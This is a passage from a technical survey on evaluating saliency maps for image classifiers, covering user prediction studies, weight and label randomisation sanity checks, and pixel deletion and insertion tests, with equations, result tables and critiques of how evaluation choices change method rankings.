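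Krishna and colleagues also asked how participants handled disagreements in their own work. Of the 14 who had encountered them, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method and two suggested metrics such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86 per cent use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do, represents 12 of these 14 people.

### Replacing opinions with a task

Researchers can give people a task with a right answer instead of asking whether they like an explanation. Participants study some maps and then predict what the model will do, or judge whether it has made a mistake. Researchers compare their accuracy with that of people who saw no maps, or who saw maps that don't depend on the model.

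Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar images along with the network's outputs. Half of them also saw saliency maps for these images. This group predicted correctly 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for the group without maps, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.045). Someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71 per cent, because the network recognised the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs. Participants didn't know this proportion, so the comparison between the groups is still fair, but neither group predicted the network's outputs well.

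The modest benefit may have come from the photographs that the network got wrong. The paper's conclusion reports an accuracy of 49.2 per cent for false alarms and 43.8 per cent for missed animals, apparently among participants with maps. The averages for all participants were 46.9 and 36.7 per cent, so those without maps would have scored about 45 and 30 per cent. The two groups would then have been about equal on photographs that the network got right. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design was not suited to comparing these kinds of photograph.

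The maps changed what people noticed. Among participants who saw maps, 84 per cent of the features they thought the network used were things a map could highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 55 per cent among those without maps. People with maps mentioned the background and colours less often, although a network may use both.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger experiment, with 1,150 participants. People studied five photographs together with the model's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new photographs without maps, and repeated the procedure twice with new examples. Hiding the maps during the test matters, because a map could otherwise give away the answer without teaching anyone how the model works. The usefulness of a method after $K$ examples is

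$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x))}{P(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x))}$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's answer, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone who studied the examples with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone who studied them without. A value above 1 means that the maps helped. A control group saw maps of visually striking areas, computed from the photograph alone.

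The experiment covered three situations. In the first, a model told huskies from wolves by relying on the background, such as snow. In the second, a model distinguished the leaves of two plant families, which is difficult for non-experts. In the third, a model often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and it had misclassified half of the photographs used. The table gives the overall usefulness scores, with significant improvements over having no maps in bold.

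| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control that ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The ranking of the methods changes with the task. Grad-CAM was the most useful for huskies and wolves, and the plain gradient was among the least useful. For leaves, the gradient tied for first. This is probably because a soft blob is enough to point out snow, while the veins and edges of a leaf require finer detail. No method helped with the foxes.

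Nguyen and colleagues tested whether maps help people notice a classifier's mistakes. They showed 320 lay participants photographs with the classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants saw nothing else. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from extremal perturbation (which searches for the pixels that best support the label), or a control map from a program that finds prominent objects without using the classifier. Another group saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

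On a mix of ordinary and deliberately manipulated ImageNet photographs, people who saw only the confidence score were right 72.4 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 72.6 per cent with Grad-CAM, 73.9 with extremal perturbation and 72.1 with the control map, and these three did not differ significantly. Accuracy was highest with similar photographs, at 76.1 per cent. On pictures of dog breeds, accuracy fell from 61.7 per cent to 56.7 with extremal perturbation and to 57.2 with similar photographs.

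That mix contained far more mistakes than a user would normally meet, so Nguyen and colleagues also weighted the results for unmanipulated photographs to match the original datasets. Similar photographs now gave the best result for dogs, at 82.9 per cent, so the choice of test images reversed the conclusion about similar photographs. On ImageNet, people with any of the three kinds of heatmap did about 6 to 8 percentage points better than a rule that accepts every label above a fixed confidence, while people with only the confidence score did 4 points better. But one of the three kinds of heatmap was the control, so the extra benefit may not have come from information about the classifier. In a follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, the six who saw similar photographs were right 76.7 per cent of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0 per cent of the time.

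Adebayo and colleagues gave 200 participants a decision closer to a developer's. Participants answered, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some classifiers relied on a spurious cue, a feature that appears with one class in the training data but has no real connection with it. The researchers warned only one of the two groups about possible spurious cues.

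With no explanation, the median rating for a flawed classifier was 4 in both groups. With SmoothGrad, the only saliency method in this part of the study, it was 3 in both. SmoothGrad made people more cautious, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so they did not reject the flawed classifier even when they knew what to look for. Only warned participants using TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a class score depends on a user-defined concept, so someone must already suspect the cue. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may be able to reveal cues that nobody suspected.

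Kares and colleagues compared opinions, performance and metrics in one experiment. Their 166 participants, mostly graduates in information technology, saw maps from Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME for 12 classes of photograph. For each class, they estimated the network's accuracy and predicted which of six further photographs it would classify correctly. The three kinds of evaluation led to different conclusions:

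- Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups.
- Participants with Grad-CAM made the best estimates of accuracy. They were off by 18.1 percentage points on average, compared with 20.3 for Guided Backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME.
- Guided Backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven metrics, including two of the three for faithfulness.

The Grad-CAM group still wrongly predicted the model's output for 37 per cent of the individual photographs, yet its average satisfaction was about 4 out of 5. People can evidently be satisfied with an explanation that does not let them predict the model well. The study shows that Grad-CAM was more useful than the alternatives for estimating accuracy, but not that it was more useful than having no map, because every participant had one.

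Whether a task measures faithfulness depends on what counts as a right answer. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants looked at maps for photographs with at least two objects and guessed which class the model was focusing on. The right answer was the class for which the researchers had generated the map. This tests whether a map points clearly to one object. If a model recognises boats by the water, a faithful map would highlight the water and score badly, because viewers would probably not guess "boat".

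### What it means when maps do not help

For the foxes, people did not predict the model better with maps than without them, and this result has at least three possible explanations.

The maps may have been unfaithful, so that people learned the wrong rule. Colin and colleagues found at most a weak relationship between usefulness and a common faithfulness metric based on deleting pixels, and in it the methods with better scores were less useful. This makes unfaithfulness a less likely explanation only if the metric measures faithfulness, which is disputed.

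Alternatively, the maps may have been faithful but hard to interpret. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, a viewer still doesn't know which ear shape the model associates with which species. Colin and colleagues favour this explanation. They measured how similar the highlighted areas of the two classes looked and found that maps were less useful where the areas were more alike. The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on six methods in three situations, and the situation with foxes differed from the other two in more than how alike the classes looked.

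Finally, people may not have needed the maps for the task, especially if it was to spot the classifier's mistakes. Someone who can see that a photograph shows a boat can confirm the label "boat" without knowing that the classifier relied on the water. Even a perfectly faithful map, which would highlight the water, would not help them and might persuade them to reject a correct label.

A study may also be too small to detect a real benefit. Nguyen and colleagues had about 32 people in each ImageNet group, and individual accuracy had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. The difference between two groups is then uncertain by roughly 4 points in either direction, so the study could easily miss a true improvement of 2 or 3 points.

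When saliency maps don't help people with a task, an extra comparison group could help show why. Researchers who planted a rule in the model can tell this group the rule in words. If the group does no better than people given no explanation, the task does not require understanding the model. If it does better but people given maps do not, the problem is in the maps or in how people read them. Asking participants to describe what a map shows would then help distinguish these two causes.

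### Using inspection to form hypotheses

Looking at maps is still useful. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step, and argue that an explanation method can be valuable for suggesting a hypothesis even if researchers need other methods to test it. Inspection can also reveal problems that no metric was designed to find. For example, the saliency maps of the boats led researchers to suspect that the Fisher vector classifier relied on water, and the classifier's behaviour on the photograph of the shipwreck on dry land then provided evidence.

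The next step is to turn a vague impression, such as "the network looks at the ears", into a prediction that could fail. One such prediction is that the network will recognise fewer cats in photographs where the ears are out of view than in photographs where an equally large part of the body is. Researchers should choose the photographs without first looking at their maps, and decide beforehand how large a difference would support the prediction. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) sets similar requirements for claims about a model's inner workings, including predictable effects of an intervention and clear criteria for success or failure. It finds that current causal methods, which intervene on a model's internal parts, do not yet meet them.

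Adebayo and colleagues test whether a model relies on a suspected spurious cue by adding the cue to images that the model assigns to other classes. They then count how many of these images the model reassigns to the class associated with the cue. They call a model spurious if more than 85 per cent of the images switch, and normal if fewer than 10 per cent do. A second saliency map would be a poor substitute for this test, because the methods they examined tended to highlight a visible tag even when the model did not rely on it.

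## Randomisation tests of whether a map depends on the trained model

A saliency map can look sensible even if it has nothing to do with the model. Randomisation tests check for this by changing the model drastically and computing the map again. If the map stays the same, it apparently doesn't depend on what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. But the same explanation method can pass or fail these tests depending on how researchers compare the maps, which layers they randomise and what they trained the model to do.

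### The two tests

The first test randomises the model's weights, the numbers that a network adjusts during training. A network's layers run from the bottom, which receives the image, to the top, which produces the class scores. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the top layer's weights with random numbers and computed the map again. They then did the same for each lower layer in turn, until no trained weights were left. In a variant, they randomised a single layer and left the others unchanged.

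The second test shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a shirt may be labelled "boot". Adebayo and colleagues trained networks until they had memorised the shuffled labels of more than 95 per cent of the training images, although their accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. They argue that if explanations of CT scans stayed the same when a network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the explanations would reveal nothing about how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

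They ran the first test on Inception v3, a network for ImageNet photographs, whose layers they randomised in 17 blocks. They ran both tests on smaller networks for MNIST and for Fashion MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They measured the similarity between maps in four ways:

- The rank correlation of the signed attributions.
- The rank correlation of the absolute values.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the average, the spread and the pattern of values in small windows.
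- The correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the direction of the edges in each part of a map.

Gradient maps of 50 photographs scored within 0.002 of zero on all four similarity measures when compared with random noise. Unrelated maps therefore score about 0 and identical ones score 1, but Adebayo and colleagues did not say how far the similarity must fall for a method to pass.

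### Which methods passed

| Method | After randomising the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into separate patches |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Map looks similar, but its signs no longer match | Signs change, but the digit is still visible |
| Guided Backpropagation | No change | Some change, but the map still covers most of the digit |

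Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. They also tried Guided Backpropagation on a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. The maps for the trained network and for one with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable.

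Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. In their maps of a bird photograph, the bird's outline was still recognisable after the weights in several blocks had been randomised. The unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and HOG all reflected this similarity to the original maps, while the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

### Why some maps look like edge detectors

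An edge detector uses only the image, so its output does not depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to that output.

They used a very small network to explain how edges get into a map. The network slides a filter of 3 by 3 weights $w$ across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. If the sum is positive, the unit at that position is on and passes the sum forward. Otherwise it is off and passes on zero. The network's output $S$ is the total. With $a = 1$ for a unit that is on and $a = 0$ for one that is off, the gradient at pixel $(i, j)$ is

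$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

The gradient therefore depends only on which of the nine units around the pixel are on. In an evenly blue patch of sky, all nine compute the same sum, so they are all on or all off, and every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, some units may be on and others off, which changes the gradient. This is how the outline of an object can appear in the map even if the filter is random.

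This example explains where edges can come from, but not why Guided Backpropagation keeps them in a large network when the plain gradient does not. To explain that difference, Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Nie and colleagues that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

Methods that multiply by the input introduce edges more directly. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied each photograph by two unrelated sets of random numbers, and the two products still resembled each other because both contained the photograph. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in such a map may conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape, even though an untrained network would have produced much the same outline.

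### Whether the sign should count

The dispute over signs began with an earlier workshop paper by largely the same team, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which reported that networks with random weights produced maps similar to those of trained networks. In *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, argued that the analysis had produced this result for their method on MNIST because it used absolute values and included pixels whose attribution is always zero.

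Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black reference image, Integrated Gradients gives all of them an attribution of exactly zero, whatever the network's weights. These shared zeros raise the rank correlation. If a share $z$ of the pixels is zero in both maps, and the remaining values are positive and unrelated, the expected rank correlation for a large image is

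$$\rho = \frac{3z}{1 + z + z^2}$$

When half of the pixels are shared zeros, this gives a correlation of 0.86, consistent with a simulation by Sundararajan and Taly that gave more than 0.8. At 80 per cent it gives 0.98, so the correlation would be almost perfect even if the two networks had nothing in common.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation of the absolute values dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomised. It fell no further because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the pixel's brightness, which is the same for both networks. Two sets of random numbers multiplied by the same image had an average correlation of 0.424, so the image alone could account for the remaining similarity. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

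In the signed maps, parts of a handwritten "8" also switched from positive to negative, and strokes that were whole in the trained network's map broke into fragments. The random networks' attributions added up to almost zero, but viewers couldn't see this because each map had its own colour scale.

The full paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports correlations with and without the sign, and its results for Integrated Gradients agree with Sundararajan and Taly's reply. The remaining disagreement is about which comparison matters. Integrated Gradients clearly depends on the weights for someone who uses the signed attributions, but someone who looks at an unsigned picture may be unable to tell the trained and untrained networks apart. Sundararajan and Taly add that they have not shown the method to be trustworthy. A signed correlation of zero is easy to achieve, since multiplying a photograph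 by random positive and negative numbers would also produce it.

### How the similarity measure affects the verdict

Grad-CAM passed in 2018, but it would probably have failed if SSIM had been the only measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed close to that of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed. The formula for SSIM suggests a possible reason. For the same window in two maps $A$ and $B$, it is

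$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{\epsilon_1 + 2\bar{A}\bar{B}}{\epsilon_1 + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{B}^2}\times\frac{\epsilon_2 + 2c_{AB}}{\epsilon_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

Here $\bar{A}$ and $\bar{B}$ are the average values in the window, $v_A$ and $v_B$ the variances, $c_{AB}$ the covariance of the two maps, and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ small constants. If both maps are zero throughout a window, both fractions equal 1, so the window counts as perfectly similar. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so its maps can contain many such windows.

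The same formula gives noisy methods better scores. If the values in two maps vary a lot but are unrelated, $c_{AB}$ is zero and the second fraction is very small. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that, as long as the covariance isn't negative, SSIM is lowest when the maps are uncorrelated. A method that returned random noise would therefore get an excellent score. They prove similar results for rank correlation and for the squared difference between maps. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so the gradient's good result may come partly from this noise rather than from dependence on the weights.

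The way maps are normalised also affects the test's result. Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map to lie between −1 and 1, so a single extreme pixel could change the scale of the whole map. Binder and colleagues instead divided each map by the square root of its average squared attribution, which depends on all the pixels.

Measures of similarity disagree sharply in some recent papers. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents a classifier for medical images with a built-in map. After randomisation, this map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but the rank correlation was negative, and the strongest 10 per cent of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, where chance would give 0.10. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose values are all positive and fairly even. For example, the maps (1.0, 1.2, 1.4) and (1.4, 1.2, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.96, although they rank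 the three pixels in opposite orders.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a similar split for LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates the Shapley values by sampling. On two of its networks, the HOG correlation stayed at about 0.86 while the rank correlation was low. Both methods divide the photograph into segments before they run the model, so the borders of the segments stay in place when the weights change, even if the attributions inside them change completely.

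Some scoring rules can miss a change in the attributions. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random and scores a method by one minus the absolute correlation between the attributions before and after. If randomisation only flipped the sign of every attribution, the correlation would be −1 and the score would be 0, the same as if nothing had changed.

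The result of a randomisation test is more convincing when several measures agree. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents a method whose maps can look like the output of an edge detector. The maps evidently contain more than edges, because those for trained and fully random networks differed on three measures across 100 photographs. Their correlation was 0.278, their cosine similarity was 0.357, and the areas they selected overlapped by only 0.042.

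### Tasks in which a good map might not change

On MNIST, maps for a trained and an untrained network could look alike even if the explanation method were perfect. A good map for the trained network should highlight the digit, and the untrained network may respond to the digit too, because the image contains nothing else. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) make this objection to randomisation tests in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and extend it to ImageNet, where the labelled object is often alone in the centre of the photograph.

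They designed tasks in which trained and untrained networks should give different maps. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. For a third task, they joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one photograph in each pair determined the label, and the trained network gave the correct label about 77 per cent of the time.

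Guided Backpropagation passed on all three tasks. For the espresso and baboon pair, it highlighted both photographs when the network was untrained, but only the espresso after training on the task. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye from a few examples, so their results provide little evidence of how often training changes the map in this way. But even one clear example refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the weights, and its failure in 2018 may have been partly due to the images. The gradient passed on the same tasks, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that existing methods may pass such tests too easily for the tests to distinguish between them.

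### What survives when the top layers are random

The first steps of the weight test leave most of the network intact. Binder and colleagues randomised the weights above layer 12 of the VGG-16 network and kept the trained weights in the lower layers. They then applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind the maps of the boats. In the resulting maps, the outline of a fish and the features of a face stayed prominent, while grass and the surface of a lake were still marked as unimportant.

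A faithful map should behave like this to some extent. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above receive no information about it, so the pixel can't affect the output, whatever weights those layers have. Its attribution should be zero before and after randomisation.

Strong signals also tend to stay strong when the weights are randomised. Binder and colleagues consider a unit that receives equal numbers of large and small signals and multiplies each by a random weight. Every large signal is at least ten times as strong as every small one. When the large signals make a positive contribution overall, the small ones match or exceed it with a probability of at most about 3 per cent. The parts of the image that produced the large signals will therefore usually still dominate the output.

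Some architectures, such as ResNets, preserve even more because their skip connections copy signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. Since the model had changed little, a faithful map should have stayed similar.

These arguments help explain why two tests rank some methods in opposite orders. Binder and colleagues also blurred the 30 patches with the highest attributions and measured how far the predicted probability fell. On three networks, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. In the randomisation test, Guided Backpropagation did worse than those three methods. Binder and colleagues, several of whom helped invent LRP, concede that blurring patches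 is an imperfect test, but their arguments about noise and surviving signals don't depend on its results.

The order in which researchers randomise the layers therefore matters. Starting at the bottom destroys the strong signals at once, whereas randomising a single layer can have almost no effect. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.92 with the original map when only the fourth layer in its results was random. The correlation was 0.02 when randomisation had reached that layer from the top, and −0.18 when it had reached it from the bottom.

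### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test in two ways. One is a smooth version that reduces the advantage of noisy methods. It adds random noise to the image 50 times and averages the resulting maps before comparing the trained network with the randomised one. It also starts randomising from the bottom layer. Averaging made the gradient and SmoothGrad maps change less under randomisation but barely affected Guided Backpropagation. On VGG-16, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34, so noise explains a small part of the difference there.

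Their efficient version abandons the comparison of maps. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat{e}$ is the map for the random network, and $p_i$ is the share of attributions that fall into the $i$-th of a set of value ranges. Complexity is high when the attributions are spread evenly over many ranges. Hedström and colleagues expect complexity to rise after randomisation because a random network's output is less informative. The score does not depend on where the attributions are in the image. If randomisation moved all the high attributions from a boat to the sky without altering their values, the score would be zero even though the map would highlight a different part of the image.

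The efficient version ranked Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing one of the best-known results of 2018. It also ranked a random attribution lower than the original test did, as it should, but in some settings it ranked Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP slightly lower still. No method was consistently best across the networks and datasets.

Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of all three tests, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A reliable test should give stable results after tiny changes to the image or model and different results after large ones. The original test did not score highest in any of the 16 settings, but every score lay between 0.52 and 0.74, and the differences were often negligible. In one setting, the three versions scored 0.651, 0.649 and 0.650. Researchers have still adopted the efficient version, for example to compare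 explanations of satellite images in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025).

### What a pass or a failure means

Passing the test means that the map depends on the weights, which is a much weaker property than faithfulness. A procedure that used the weights only to seed a random-number generator would produce a completely different map for every network, but the maps would be meaningless. A map that wrongly highlights the hull for a network that relies on the water could also change completely when the weights are randomised.

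A larger change also doesn't mean a better method. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to decide whether randomisation has any effect. All the methods that Hedström and colleagues tested, including Guided Backpropagation, pass by that standard. Researchers still rank methods by how much their maps change, however. For example, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the published criticism and treats the test as a complementary diagnostic, but still describes the version of its method with the lowest similarity as the "best".

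A failure is harder to interpret, because the cause may be the explanation method, the architecture, the task or the similarity measure. Some of these causes are quick to check. If the class scores also hardly changed, an unchanged map may be correct, and randomising every layer would be a fairer test. If only one measure indicates a failure, the researcher can look for shared zeros, dropped signs or fixed segment borders. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies Integrated Gradients to a weather model, correlates the maps of the trained and randomised models with each other and with the input. If both maps closely resemble the input, that may explain why they resemble each other.

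Ruling out the task as the cause takes more work, because it requires training a network on images where the relevant object is not the only prominent one. If a method still highlights the espresso and the baboon equally after the network has learned to ignore the baboon, the method is probably at fault.

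## Deleting and inserting pixels

A saliency map can depend on the trained weights and still highlight pixels that hardly matter to the model. Deletion tests check the highlighted pixels more directly, by replacing them and recording how the model's output changes. If a classifier recognises boats by the water, painting over the water should lower the "boat" score more than painting over an equally large patch of sky. These tests are among the most popular measures of faithfulness, but their results depend heavily on what replaces the removed pixels.

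### From a saliency map to a score

The procedure for colour photographs goes back to Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. It has five steps:

1. Sort the pixels, or small regions of pixels, by attribution.
2. Replace the first few with something else, such as black or random noise.
3. Run the model on the altered image and record its output for the class.
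4. Continue down the list until a fixed number of pixels, or all of them, are gone.
5. Plot the output against the number of steps and measure the area under or over the curve.

With the most relevant regions first, a good attribution should make the output fall steeply, leaving a large area above the curve. Samek and colleagues call their score the area over the perturbation curve:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

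Here $f$ is the model's output for the class, $x^{(0)}$ is the original image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps, and the angle brackets denote an average over all images. They filled 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random noise, which altered 15.7 per cent of each image. LRP scored higher than the gradient on all three of their photograph collections.

The deletion score uses the area under the curve instead, so lower is better. The algorithm that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko give in *Supplementary material for "RISE"* sets pixels to zero until none are left. The insertion score reverses the process. It starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the original pixels back, most relevant first, so a good attribution should make the output rise quickly. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the two scores as

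$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{del}}\big), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{ins}}\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of pixels. In $x^{(k)}_{\text{del}}$ the $k$ most relevant pixels have their replacement values and the rest are original, while in $x^{(k)}_{\text{ins}}$ it is the other way round.

Researchers can also remove the least relevant pixels first. If the attribution is good, the output should then stay high for as long as possible. Removing all but the $k$ most relevant pixels produces the same image as inserting those $k$ pixels, provided that both methods use the same replacement values. The least-relevant-first curve is then the insertion curve in reverse. The replacement values often differ, however, because many researchers replace deleted pixels with black but insert pixels into a blurred copy of the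 image.

### A model with two features

A model with two features shows why the replacement value matters. Suppose the output is $f(x) = x_1 + 3x_2$ and the input is $(2, 0.5)$, so the output is 3.5. The gradient is $(1, 3)$, which ranks feature 2 first. Gradient times input is $(2, 1.5)$, which ranks feature 1 first. The table gives the deletion scores of both methods for two choices of replacement values.

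| Replacement values | Method | Removed first | Output after each step | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Gradient times input | Feature 1 | 1.5, then 0 | **0.75** |
| (0, 0) | Gradient | Feature 2 | 2, then 0 | 1 |
| (1.5, 0) | Gradient times input | Feature 1 | 3, then 1.5 | 2.25 |
| (1.5, 0) | Gradient | Feature 2 | 2, then 1.5 | **1.75** |

When the replacement value is zero for both features, removing feature 1 lowers the model's output by 2 and removing feature 2 lowers it by 1.5, so gradient times input scores better than the gradient. When the replacement value is 1.5 for feature 1 and zero for feature 2, the drops are 0.5 and 1.5, and the gradient scores better. The model and the two attributions are the same in both cases.

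In any linear model with weights $w_i$, replacing feature $i$ by $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, so the best order deletes the features with the largest values of this product first. Integrated Gradients produces exactly this product as its attribution when its starting input is $r$. Gradient times input also gives the best order when every replacement value is zero, and the gradient does when the replacement lowers every feature by the same amount, as the values 1.5 and 0 do here. A deletion test on a linear model therefore favors the method that represents an absent feature in the same way as the test.

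In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) conclude from the linear case that researchers should not use deletion to judge the gradient. As in the example of the two investments, a poor score could just mean that the gradient and deletion measure different things.

Deletion and insertion always agree on the best order of features in a linear model, because adding a feature changes the output by exactly as much as removing it. In neural networks, features interact, so the two scores can diverge. Suppose either a hull or a sail is enough for a classifier to recognise a boat. Deleting the hull from a picture that shows both hardly lowers the output, because the sail is still there. But inserting the hull into a blank image raises the output almost to its full value. Both results describe the classifier correctly, even though the hull seems unimportant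 under deletion and decisive under insertion.

### Rankings that change with the replacement value

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Back to the Baseline*, using a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 photographs, with 11 different replacement values. Some values were noise or a single colour, and others were derived from the image itself, for example by shuffling its pixels or scrambling its spatial frequencies. The ranking of the methods varied so much that Picard and colleagues consider deletion unreliable for comparing them. A researcher could favour a particular method by choosing a suitable replacement value.

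They also give two propositions about linear models. If the replacement value is zero, the deletion score is best for gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, which all rank the features by $w_i x_i$. This agrees with the two-feature example. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature, the gradient and SmoothGrad, which rank the features by $w_i$, supposedly score best.

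The proposition about noise is wrong as stated. Noise between 0 and 1 raises each altered feature by 0.5 on average, so the expected output after $k$ steps is

$$f(x) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_{u_i}$$

where $u_i$ is the $i$-th feature in the order of removal. Altering the features with the largest weights first makes this sum as large as possible at every step. Because a low deletion score is good, the gradient's order gets the worst possible score. It would get the best one if the noise lowered every feature by 0.5 on average. With noise that averages zero, the expected output would never change and every order would tie. The experiments use yet another rule, which fills pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them, so that the expected cost in a linear model would be $w_i(x_i - 0.5)$. The error does not affect the main conclusion, since the two-feature example shows that the best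 method for a linear model can change with the replacement value.

A seemingly minor change to the evaluation can alter which explanation method scores best. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three methods on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, first replacing pixels with uniform noise and then blurring them instead. Both are common choices. Lower scores are better, and the best in each column is in bold.

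| Method | Uniform noise | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | **19.31** |
| Gradient | **20.23** | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Wickstrøm and colleagues then looked for settings that would favour a chosen method, varying the replacement, the number of pixels removed per step and whether to normalise the attributions. These choices allow 18 combinations, all of which a reviewer would probably accept. They could make any of the three methods come first on a set of chest X-rays. On ImageNet, the gradient stayed ahead in every setting they tabulated, but they could reduce its lead to less than 1 per cent.

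The order of removal is another source of disagreement. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) ranked six explanation methods and a random order in 40 set-ups, combining five ways of filling removed regions, four region sizes and two networks. Removing the most relevant regions first gave 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first gave 23. The table ranks three of the methods from best to worst for two ways of filling the regions. One copies in parts of a random training image, and the other uses a diffusion model, an image generator that invents a plausible filling from the surroundings.

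| Removal order | Parts of training images | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients |
| Least relevant first | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient |

Integrated Gradients is first or last in all four of these rankings. Changing only the filling or only the removal order switches it between first and last, and changing both restores the original ranking.

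### Lost evidence or a strange image

As Sundararajan and colleagues objected, the output may fall because the altered image is unlike the training data, not because the model has lost evidence it was using.

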